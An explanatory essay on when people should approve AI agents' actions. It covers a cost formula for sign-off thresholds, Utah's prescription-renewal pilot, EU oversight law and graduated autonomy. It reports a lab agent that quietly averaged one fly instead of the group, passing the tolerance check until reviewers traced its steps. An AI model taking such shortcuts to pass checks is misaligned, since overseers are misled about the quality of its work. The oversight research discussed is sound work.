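# When people should sign off on the decisions of AI agents whose reliability is only partly established

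## What a sign-off threshold is and how the cost of error sets it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending, paying, deleting or prescribing. Companies and public bodies that use agents must decide which actions an agent may take alone and which a person must approve first. They often have to decide while the agent's reliability is only partly established, meaning it has some record on the task but too little to estimate its error rate precisely.

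Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, compares the case with the shop's policy and proposes a refund amount. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, lists cancelled orders, payments and large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

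The shop can supervise this agent in three ways. It can require sign-off, which means a person must approve a proposed action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes software in which a developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels a customer's order, as needing approval. When the agent chooses to use that tool, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the step. The shop can instead rely on review after the fact, checking all or a sample of the refunds after they have gone through. Nobody waits, but the shop has to recover any money paid in error. Or a person can watch the agent at work, with the power to stop it. That helps only if some time passes between the first sign of trouble and the damage. Someone watching a batch of 400 refunds can halt it after the first dozen, but a single refund is over before anyone can react.

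People who work with agents every day tend to move from approving each action towards letting the agent act and interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of its turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not a loss of oversight. That is plausible, although a count of interruptions doesn't show whether they came in time. Programmers can also undo most of what a coding agent does to their files, so stepping in late is much less risky for them than for a shop.

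### The roles left to people

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the part that the user still plays. Their five roles run from the least autonomous agent to the most:

- Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator: user and agent both plan and act, and the user can take over at any moment.
- Consultant: the agent plans and acts over long stretches, and asks the user for advice and preferences along the way.
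- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it cannot go on alone, because it has failed, lacks a password or has reached an action that needs sign-off.
- Observer: the agent needs no one, and the user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Sign-off belongs mainly to the fourth role, the approver. The first role, the operator, also approves the agent's suggestions, but an operator has done the planning and knows the context, whereas an approver may first see a proposal when the request arrives. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will rubber-stamp requests. They consider the approver's role best suited to work with many lower-stakes decisions.

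They mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A shop could require a very able refund agent to ask before every payment, or let a mediocre one issue refunds under $5 on its own. So a high benchmark score does not determine how much an agent should do unsupervised.

The sign-off threshold is the rule that separates actions an agent may take alone from those that need sign-off. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy unlimited. Most people would agree that sign-off should go to consequential decisions, those where an error would cause serious loss or be hard to undo. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may have trouble telling which decisions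 those are. Even when the consequential decisions are marked, the shop needs to know how large and how likely a loss must be to justify interrupting a person.

### The basic rule

If a proposed refund has probability p of being wrong, and the shop loses L when a wrong refund goes ahead, then without review the shop expects to lose p·L.

An approver stops some of the wrong proposals. The share stopped is the catch rate, d, so review saves p·d·L on average. Against that saving stand two costs. One is the cost of the review itself, c, which includes the approver's time and the customer's wait. The other comes from false rejection, the stopping of a proposal that was in fact sound. If the approver stops a share f of the sound proposals and each such mistake costs B, the expected cost is (1 − p)·f·B. Review pays when

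p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

Moving the terms in p to one side gives the error rate above which sign-off is worth having:

p* = (c + f·B) / (d·L + f·B)

Suppose an agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and each wrong refund costs the shop $500. A review costs $3, and the approver wrongly refuses 5% of sound refunds, which costs $10 each in complaints and rework. If the approver catches half of the wrong refunds, the threshold p* is 3.5 / 250.5, or about 1.4%. The agent's error rate is above that, so sign-off saves money. If the approver catches one in ten, p* rises to 3.5 / 50.5, or about 6.9%, and sign-off loses money.

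In a thousand refunds, 20 are wrong, and without review they cost the shop $10,000. The better approver stops ten of them, which saves $5,000. Reviews cost $3,000 and refusing 49 sound refunds costs $490, so the shop comes out $1,510 ahead. The worse approver stops only two, which saves $1,000 for the same $3,490, so the shop loses $2,490 compared with no review. At these prices, an approver has to catch about 35% of the wrong refunds for sign-off to break even. The agent is the same in both cases, so a shop can't set a threshold from its agent's error rate alone; it also needs to know the approver's catch rate. Catch rates measured in practice vary a great deal.

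Many published rules ignore how accurate the approver is. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) says an agent should escalate, or hand the decision to a person, when its chance of error exceeds the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. This is the formula above with d set to 100% and f to zero, which assumes the person is always right. For the refund agent, it gives a threshold of 3 / 500, or 0.6%, less than half the 1.4% threshold for an approver who catches one error in two. With that approver, a shop that followed the rule would lose a little on each review of a refund with an error rate between 0.6% and 1.4%.

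Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, instead includes the error that remains after human review in the rule for sending a case to review. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar also asks organisations to record four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. An organisation would need counts of the first three to work out d and f. The fourth has no symbol in the formula, but an organisation that counted it could include the extra time in c.

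Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked when a doctor should order a test before treating, given that the test costs something and is sometimes wrong. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the resulting "test threshold", which matches the formula for p* term by term. The catch rate corresponds to the test's sensitivity, a false rejection to a false positive, B to the harm of treating a healthy patient, and L to the benefit of treating a sick one.

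The medical version also has an upper limit, a probability of disease above which the doctor should skip the test and treat. The counterpart for an agent is the error rate above which the shop does better to refuse all the agent's proposals than to pay someone to sort them. With the figures above and an approver who catches half the errors, that rate is about 2.5%, so sign-off is the best of the three options only between 1.4% and 2.5%. The band is narrow because refusing a sound refund costs only $10 in the example. That may be fair for an occasional mistake that the customer can appeal, but if the shop refused everyone, each refusal would soon cost much more and the upper limit would rise. On the example's figures, sign-off by the approver who catches one in ten errors is not worth paying for at any error rate.

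Doctors' habits show the risk of setting such thresholds by intuition. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before treatment is justified. Calculation put the figure at about 2–3%, while most physicians gave 20–50%. One explanation they offer is that doctors are more troubled by harm from treating a patient than by harm from withholding treatment. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far from the 52.5% that the same people gave by intuition. Managers who must answer for wrong refunds but never hear about slow ones could well set a sign-off threshold that is just as far off, whether too high or too low.

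Two of the quantities also change when the threshold changes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models software that scores each action for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person. In this model, the reviewer's reliability falls as requests pile up, and the number of requests depends on the threshold. If a shop lowers its threshold to be safe, its approver has more to read and catches a smaller share of errors, so reviewing each refund is worth less than the shop had estimated. The cost c behaves similarly. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes in it the extra waiting that a review imposes on everything else in the reviewer's queue. Three dollars may be right on a quiet Tuesday and far too low in the week after Christmas, when the same minutes delay hundreds of other customers. A fixed threshold is therefore at best right for a typical load.

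### When the error rate is itself uncertain

So far p has been a known number, but for an agent whose reliability is only partly established, p is an estimate, perhaps a very rough one. For a single decision with a fixed loss, that roughness is not itself a reason for more sign-off. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* presents the standard principle, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each possible cost by its probability. Expected loss rises in a straight line with p, so only the average estimate of p matters. Suppose one agent is known to err on 2% of refunds, while another, as far as the shop can tell, is equally likely to err on none or on 4%. The expected loss on the next refund is $10 with either agent, and the threshold is the same.

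The difference between the two agents matters once the shop can learn about p from its reviews. If the shop has the second agent and an approver who catches half the errors, reviewing every refund still gains an average of $1.51 each. But after a couple of hundred reviews the shop will have a good idea of which agent it has, since the chance of catching no errors in 200 reviews is less than 2% if the agent errs 4% of the time. The shop can then stop reviewing if the agent is flawless, or continue, at a gain of $6.52 a refund, if it is not. Averaged over the two possibilities, the gain from then on is $3.26 a refund, more than double the gain from reviewing every refund regardless. An early review is therefore worth more than its effect on the refund it checks, and this extra value is larger the less the shop knows about p.

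The shop learns slowly about an agent if the approver misses most errors. With a catch rate of 10%, the agent with a 4% error rate would pass 200 reviews without a catch about 45% of the time, so a clean run would be weak evidence that the agent is reliable. Checking a sample of refunds after the fact gives the same kind of information as sign-off without making customers wait. The value of learning is therefore a reason for some kind of review, but a reason for sign-off only where the shop cannot tolerate the errors it would be learning from.

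Uncertainty matters again when one fault repeats across many actions. Human clerks mostly make separate mistakes, but an agent that misreads a clause in the returns policy will misread it for every customer the clause covers, until someone notices. If an average error rate of 2% reflects a 2% chance that the agent gets all of the next thousand refunds wrong, the expected loss is still $10,000, but it comes from a 2% chance of losing $500,000.

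This favours sign-off at the start of a run, because an approver who stops the first bad refund can also stop the rest. If the approver had an independent 50% chance of spotting the fault in each refund, they would find it within five refunds 97% of the time. With a 10% chance, they would find it within 30 refunds about 96% of the time. These figures are generous, since someone who misses a fault once because they lack some knowledge is likely to miss it again for the same reason. Still, an approver who is not worth paying to check every refund may be worth paying to check the first few dozen after the agent or the policy changes.

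Repetition also changes how much review is best. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. If the harm per action is constant, the best policy is to review everything when expected harm exceeds the review cost, and otherwise to review nothing. But if harm per action grows with the share of actions left unreviewed, because errors spread through later unchecked steps, partial review becomes the best policy for agents with smaller stakes. In the model, this means reviewing about a fifth of actions when harm is about a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when harm is 80% of it. These figures come from a conceptual model with chosen parameters, not from any deployment. Still, an organization that assumed constant harm would conclude that its low-stakes agent needed no review, when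 partial review might be better.

Some losses cannot be recovered. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's mistake, which the user can read and discard, with an agent's, which changes something outside the conversation and may be impossible to reverse. An early irreversible step can also limit what anyone can do to repair later ones, so L covers everything that follows from it. Such losses undermine the averaging that the calculation depends on, because a shop that loses $500 today can make it up over the next thousand refunds only if it stays in business.

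Suppose the shop has $20,000 in reserve, enough to cover forty wrong refunds, and plans to let the agent handle a thousand refunds unreviewed. If the agent's error rate is known to be 2%, about twenty refunds will go wrong, and the chance of reaching forty is less than one in ten thousand. If the error rate is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the average is still 2%, but that chance rises to about one in four. Uncertainty about the error rate now matters a great deal, and paying for sign-off that the formula wouldn't justify can be sensible as a kind of insurance.

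Reversibility also determines whether review after the fact can replace sign-off. If a later check can recover a share r of the loss, it saves about p·d·r·L and delays nobody. Where r is close to 1, as with a change to a draft document, a later check saves nearly as much as sign-off without the delay. Where r is close to zero, it saves almost nothing in that case and is useful only for what people learn from it. Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million actions by agents built on the company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is even roughly right, requiring sign-off for every irreversible action would add little work for people. However, about half of the actions in the sample were software engineering, and Claude classified each action in isolation, so the figure would miss harm that builds up over several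 harmless-looking steps.

### How published rules express the same idea

Armesto and Kolb (2026), two researchers at the software company Taller Technologies, give the most explicit rule of this kind in *Toward a Science of Intent*. They define a "delegation envelope", a region of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. An action lies inside the envelope only if the agent has understood the request, has relied on admissible evidence, is following a permitted procedure and has the authority to act. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it.

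Since an agent can seldom be certain that all four conditions hold, Armesto and Kolb add a risk-sensitive version. The agent may act alone only if the probability that they all hold reaches a required level, which never falls as the action becomes more severe. They don't specify the exact curve. If wrong refunds are the only thing at stake, the refund formula gives one, because the confidence required to act alone is then 1 − p*. The table keeps the earlier costs and varies the loss.

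| Loss from a wrong refund | Confidence needed to act alone, if the approver catches 50% of errors | Confidence needed to act alone, if the approver catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 86.3% | 36.4% |
| $500 | 98.6% | 93.1% |
| $5,000 | 99.86% | 99.3% |

Required confidence rises with severity in both columns, as Armesto and Kolb say it should. But their definition doesn't account for the second column, because it leaves out the person to whom the agent escalates. It does cover the agent's authority, which the formula omits. A refund can be correct to the cent and still fall outside the envelope because nobody authorized the agent to pay it.

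Their worked example is an agent that has to rebook a business trip. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It can then place a hold on a fare and draft a notice to the traveller. It asks first if the increase is near the cap, and it must not change an international itinerary without approval. Money caps like this one are thresholds on L, with p assumed to be steady. For the refund agent with its 2% error rate, the equivalent cap would be about $349 with the better approver and about $1,745 with the worse one, assuming that large refunds go wrong no more often than small ones.

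Splitting a large action into smaller ones can get it past a cap. For example, three refunds of $200 to the same customer could pass where one of $600 would not. Armesto and Kolb address this by requiring limits on the whole sequence, including its cumulative risk, as well as on each step. Their example is a person who may draft a payment instruction and may approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. They present a conceptual framework and report no deployed system that uses it.

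Simpler rules often replace the trade-off with separate triggers. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), an agent escalates if its confidence is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. It therefore escalates an irreversible action however confident it is. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Such rules are cruder than the formula but much easier to apply, because nobody has to estimate p for each proposal. They also err on the side of caution where a loss would be permanent.

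An agent that decides for itself when to ask for sign-off will behave as if it had a threshold even if nobody sets one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions taken from real records, such as loan applications and hotel bookings, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and had them choose between acting and escalating. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. When the researchers stated that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold, and let GPT-5-mini reason more, it chose correctly 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A small model that they trained on the rule followed it almost perfectly. These are no longer leading models, and newer ones may do better unprompted,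 but a real agent would have to estimate the accuracy figure that the experiment supplied. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that consistently overestimating or underestimating accuracy raises costs, because an overconfident agent acts too often and an underconfident one asks too often.

Businesses tend to describe these quantities in words. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from the MIT research centre CISR based on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, roughly corresponds to p. Risk, meaning how much an error costs and how hard it is to reverse, roughly corresponds to L. One of the companies, the telecommunications provider One NZ, lets agents act for customers within set limits, partly for reasons that concern c and d, since putting a person on every question would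 slow the service without necessarily improving it.

One NZ also has a rule that it must never get a customer's price wrong, which fits the formula badly. Taken literally, "never" makes L infinite, so no error rate above zero would be low enough. A more natural reading is that the company is unwilling to trade pricing errors off against other things, and people often feel the same about decisions on their health, liberty or money.

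The main views on sign-off differ in how they treat this formula. Those who want a qualified person to approve every consequential decision think that L is large and that such a person's d is high enough to matter. Supporters of graduated autonomy, which relaxes sign-off in stages as the agent meets stated conditions, expect a growing record to show that p is low. Others would use an automated check, software that lets a proposed action proceed, blocks it or sends it to a person. Their case depends on whether software can identify the proposals with a high p or a high L. Supported decision-making, which comes from disability law, is an arrangement in which a person gets help with a decision but still makes it. It raises a doubt about the formula itself, which has no term for whose decision it is.

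## The case for a qualified person approving every consequential decision

The strictest view is that a qualified person should approve each consequential decision before it takes effect, however good the agent's record. Doctors made this case in Utah in 2026, over a prescription-renewal agent owned by Doctronic, a health technology company. The agent asks patients about their medicines and medical history, confirms the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, and can renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set up the pilot under a programme that lets it temporarily waive regulations to test AI. A physician currently approves every renewal, but the plan is to move in stages to checking only a sample afterwards.

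On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the profession, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making": adjusting doses, watching for side effects and new drug interactions, and checking that the medicine still works. They warned that without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected to learning of the agreement only after the system was live.

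The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. Its main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that the pilot was operating safely because a licensed physician was already reviewing every refill. That answers the call for suspension, but it relies on the same check that the board was defending. The remaining dispute was over whether the state should ever remove that check. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, joined its Utah chapter in urging the board to oppose renewals that no physician reviews at the time. The American Medical Association adopted a similar policy that month, under which AI should be, in the AMA's words, "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker".

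Doctors have a professional stake in who may prescribe, and Doctronic has a commercial one, so the arguments are worth considering separately from the people making them. The four arguments for requiring approval are that a professional sees context the agent lacks, that someone must be answerable, that the person affected is owed a human decision, and that whoever wants to remove the check must prove that doing so is safe.

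### What a professional can see

The College argues that a prescription renewal is often more complicated than it looks. The right decision may depend on recent symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses, whether the patient has been taking the pills, or a change in what the treatment is for. A refill request can also lead a doctor to discover that a condition is getting worse.

The state replied that the agent must ask about much of this too. It has to screen for side effects, analyse interactions, confirm allergies and assess whether the drug still works, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. If so, the physician's advantage must come from judging the same information better or from having information the agent lacks. The approver will have that extra information only if they can look beyond the agent's file.

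A reviewer can catch many more errors with access to information the agent lacked. Suppose an agent makes 100 wrong prescription renewals. In 60 of them, the decisive fact, such as a recent blood test, is missing from the file. In the other 40, the agent had the fact but misjudged it. A doctor who reads the same file and spots nine in ten of the misjudgements catches 36 of the 100 errors, and even a perfect reader would catch only 40. If the doctor can also open the patient's medical record, and it contains the missing fact in half of the 60 cases, a perfect reader could catch 70.

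The state promises review by a licensed physician, but not necessarily the patient's own. A doctor who has treated someone for ten years may remember why a colleague lowered a dose, whereas a stranger has to find the reason in the record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to that record, and weighs the advantages of access against the information American clinicians routinely rely on to renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, but if doctors often renew prescriptions with little information, that counts against the board's picture of ordinary refills as much as it supports the agent's use of limited information.

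Professional knowledge can also reveal errors that don't show in the result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its routine tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

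Recognising this as an error required knowledge of the laboratory's methods, which supports requiring a *qualified* approver. But the same people had already accepted the result when it was all they looked at, and their expertise helped only once they had examined how the agent reached it.

### Someone to answer for the decision

A physician who carelessly approves a harmful renewal can lose their licence or face a malpractice claim, but an agent cannot. The College says that automated renewals leave questions of liability unresolved and wants responsibility clearly assigned before the state reduces physician review.

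One purpose of responsibility is to give an injured patient someone to claim against. This doesn't require sign-off, because a legislature could make the company liable for its agent's errors, much as employers are often liable for their staff's. The College itself wants developers to be accountable for how their models perform. A patient may be better off with a claim against a company than against a single doctor who spent a minute on the case.

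A better argument for sign-off is that responsibility should also make people careful. Someone who expects to answer for a decision, for instance in a malpractice claim, has a reason to read it properly, but also needs the time to do so. A doctor who has to sign 600 renewals in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, including everything on the board's list.

Other pressures can outweigh the threat altogether and make agreeing with the system the safest choice for an approver. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, gives several examples. One is Robodebt, the system that Australia used from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many passed them without proper review because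 their targets rewarded volume. In Poland, managers at some job centres discouraged or forbade staff to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories. Staff may also fear overruling a system that later turns out to have been right.

Critics therefore say that a signature can shift blame without improving the decision. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone". A person placed beside an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure that others designed, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The EDPS gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver was distracted, but also that Uber had not done enough in its design to make sure the driver was paying attention.

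This criticism doesn't remove the need for accountability, but it changes who should be held accountable. Whoever sets the approver's workload, targets and access to records largely determines what the approver can catch, so an organisation should not be able to escape its own liability by getting a signature. The EDPS similarly says that if a controller misses an alert, the investigator should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle.

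### A decision owed to the person affected

Some people would want a human to decide their case even if an organisation's agent made fewer mistakes than its staff. Someone refused a loan or a benefit may want to be heard by a person who can recognise an unusual case and make an exception. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, partly protects this interest by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A mistake over a $20 refund would normally be too minor to qualify.

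An organisation may still decide by machine alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. To use sensitive data, including health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, as well as safeguards.

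In many cases, then, Article 22 guarantees human review on request after a decision, not sign-off before it. Utah's pilot is outside the GDPR but similarly lets patients and pharmacists ask for a physician's review at any stage. This protects people who know something has gone wrong, but a patient who gets the renewal they asked for has little reason to complain, even if the drug is no longer right for them. Review on request is therefore most useful against refusals, but the risk that worries the board comes mainly from approvals.

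An organisation might try to escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities closed off that route in guidelines of 2018. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A token gesture isn't enough. Courts have taken a similar line:

- In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. The human who makes the final decision at the bank does not necessarily take the case outside Article 22.
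- The same year the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had been involved, but the court found that it had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic.

The EDPS paper, which offers no legal interpretation, gives four practical conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. A high rate of agreement alone doesn't show that people are relying heavily on the system. Spanish police followed the risk ratings of VioGén, a domestic violence tool, in 95% of cases, which could mean that the tool was good, that the officers deferred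 to it, or both.

The condition about intentions is the hardest to meet. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An applicant judged by such a reviewer gets a human decision, but perhaps little of the consideration that makes people want one.

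Article 22 may change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR, had not yet passed and that member states disagreed about its content.

### What builders have to provide

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. How much of this the law requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight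 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Requiring a person to approve every consequential decision would go further than Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A company could comply with a well-designed system that people monitor and can interrupt, if that oversight suits the risk.

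The obligations are also not yet in force. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

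Passi and Singh explain why a law about how agents are designed may do more than a rule requiring someone to sign off. They divide oversight into four parts: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since people can't use a pause button well if they can't tell when to press it. But a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done, and in the products they studied, builders concentrated on intervention and, to some extent, control.

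Even a complete record of agents' work can be hard to check. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words. An agent's own explanation is no substitute for the record, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

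In the biology laboratory, the task was to classify a fly's legs as planted or moving. It helped that the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates these legs, so two lines rising together would have shown at a glance that something was wrong. For a prescription, the equivalent might be to show the latest blood test and any newly prescribed drug next to the proposed renewal. But a graph exposes only some errors. The researcher also described a fault that shifts every label by one video frame because two programming languages start counting from different numbers, and the graph can still look plausible when this happens.

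Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of an agent's output and see the steps behind it. They want organisations to give reviewers time and training, to secure access to logs, and to decide in advance who may halt an agent or demand a rerun. Their evidence comes largely from fieldwork in a laboratory whose staff had the job of investigating agents' failures, and they don't measure how many more errors a reviewer would catch with better tools. Still, they explain convincingly how sign-off can fail even when the approver is competent and conscientious. They also acknowledge that agents lose much of their value if users have to review every action.

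### Who has to prove what

The College asks the board to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" independently validated evidence shows they are safe, effective and equitable. It does not accept agreement between the agent and the reviewing physicians as sufficient, which is reasonable because they would also agree if both overlooked the same drug interaction. The College wants evaluations to look for missed problems, medication errors, wrongful approvals and refusals, and worse results for disadvantaged groups.

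There are good reasons to put this burden on whoever removes the check. Doctronic holds the data and stands to gain from automation, while patients would bear the harm. If the state removes sign-off too early, it can also no longer stop an error before it reaches anyone. Sampling decisions afterwards is a weaker protection because, as the EDPS points out, it can miss errors in the cases nobody selects.

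The argument's weakness is its assumption that the existing check is safe. The College cites no evidence that a physician's approval of routine renewals meets the standard it sets for the agent, and keeping the check can also harm patients. *Medical Economics* (2026) reported Doctronic's example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and can't see a doctor for three weeks. Such a patient may skip doses, which the company said raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack.

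That example shows the burden of needing an appointment more than the burden of sign-off. In the pilot's current stage, the agent takes the history and a physician approves the renewal, so a patient without a regular doctor doesn't have to wait three weeks. If the physician responds within the hour, the patient gets most of the benefit. The main drawback is then the demand on the physician's time, which matters more as the service grows. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the Associated Press that handing over routine tasks could let doctors manage thousands more patients, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

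No one has yet shown how much patients gain, either. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) noted that patients must start online and photograph an old label. These requirements may exclude people who are less comfortable with technology, and they don't help those who discover at the pharmacy that their prescription has lapsed.

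Even a free and instant review can do harm if the reviewer refuses sound renewals. Suppose an approver catches half of the wrong renewals and refuses 5% of the sound ones. If a wrongful refusal does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful renewal, then by the formula for the sign-off threshold, review does more harm than good when the agent's error rate is below about 1%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is about 9%. For most drugs, a short interruption is probably much less harmful than a wrongful renewal, especially when the patient can go straight to another doctor. But the College itself warns that interrupting treatment inappropriately can cause serious harm, so keeping the review while waiting for evidence is not always the cautious choice.

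Part of the board's complaint was about the approval of the pilot itself. Its members want people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal before launch. The state says that several medical professionals did review this one, and it has offered the board a part in assessing later proposals. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, described the experience differently to the Associated Press: "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." Reviewing a programme once takes far less work than reviewing each of its decisions. Society already treats doctors this way, requiring them to train under supervision and pass examinations before they may prescribe alone. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that AI prescribers should have to meet comparably rigorous standards.

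A standard of that kind needs a pass mark. In its letter, the College lists the kinds of evidence it would want but gives no acceptable error rate or number of cases, so neither Doctronic nor the state could tell when they had enough evidence.

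## The case for relaxing approval as a record of good decisions builds up

Utah's doctors and officials disagreed about ending physician review partly because nobody had said how much evidence would justify it. Supporters of graduated autonomy would set the conditions in advance and relax sign-off as the agent's record meets them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety, likewise says organisations should use performance data to decide when to relax their approval requirements.

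Supporters of graduated autonomy accept much of the case for a qualified approver, since early reviews both stop errors and show how common they are. But they would relax the check once the record suggests that errors are so rare that wrongly refused renewals do more harm than the review prevents.

### Entrustment in medical training

Hospitals have long had to decide how much to leave to people whose reliability is only partly established, because they train junior doctors on real patients. In 2005 the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed making that decision one activity at a time. An "entrustable professional activity" is a piece of work, such as admitting a patient to a ward, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is ready for it. The same trainee may admit patients alone and still need a senior colleague in the room for a lumbar puncture. The usual scale of supervision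 has five levels:

1. The trainee only observes.
2. The trainee acts with a supervisor present.
3. The trainee acts alone, but a supervisor can come quickly if needed and may check the work later.
4. The trainee acts unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises others.

For an agent, sign-off corresponds roughly to level 2 and review after the fact to level 3. A low error rate isn't enough to move a trainee up from level 2, because it doesn't show that they can recognise when to call for help once the supervisor has left the room.

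Medical educators also distinguish two ways of trusting a trainee. A supervisor can make an ad hoc decision on the day, for one patient, based on what they happen to have seen. Standing permission comes from a summative decision, which a committee makes using many observations by several people. The Singapore Consensus calls for something closer to a summative decision.

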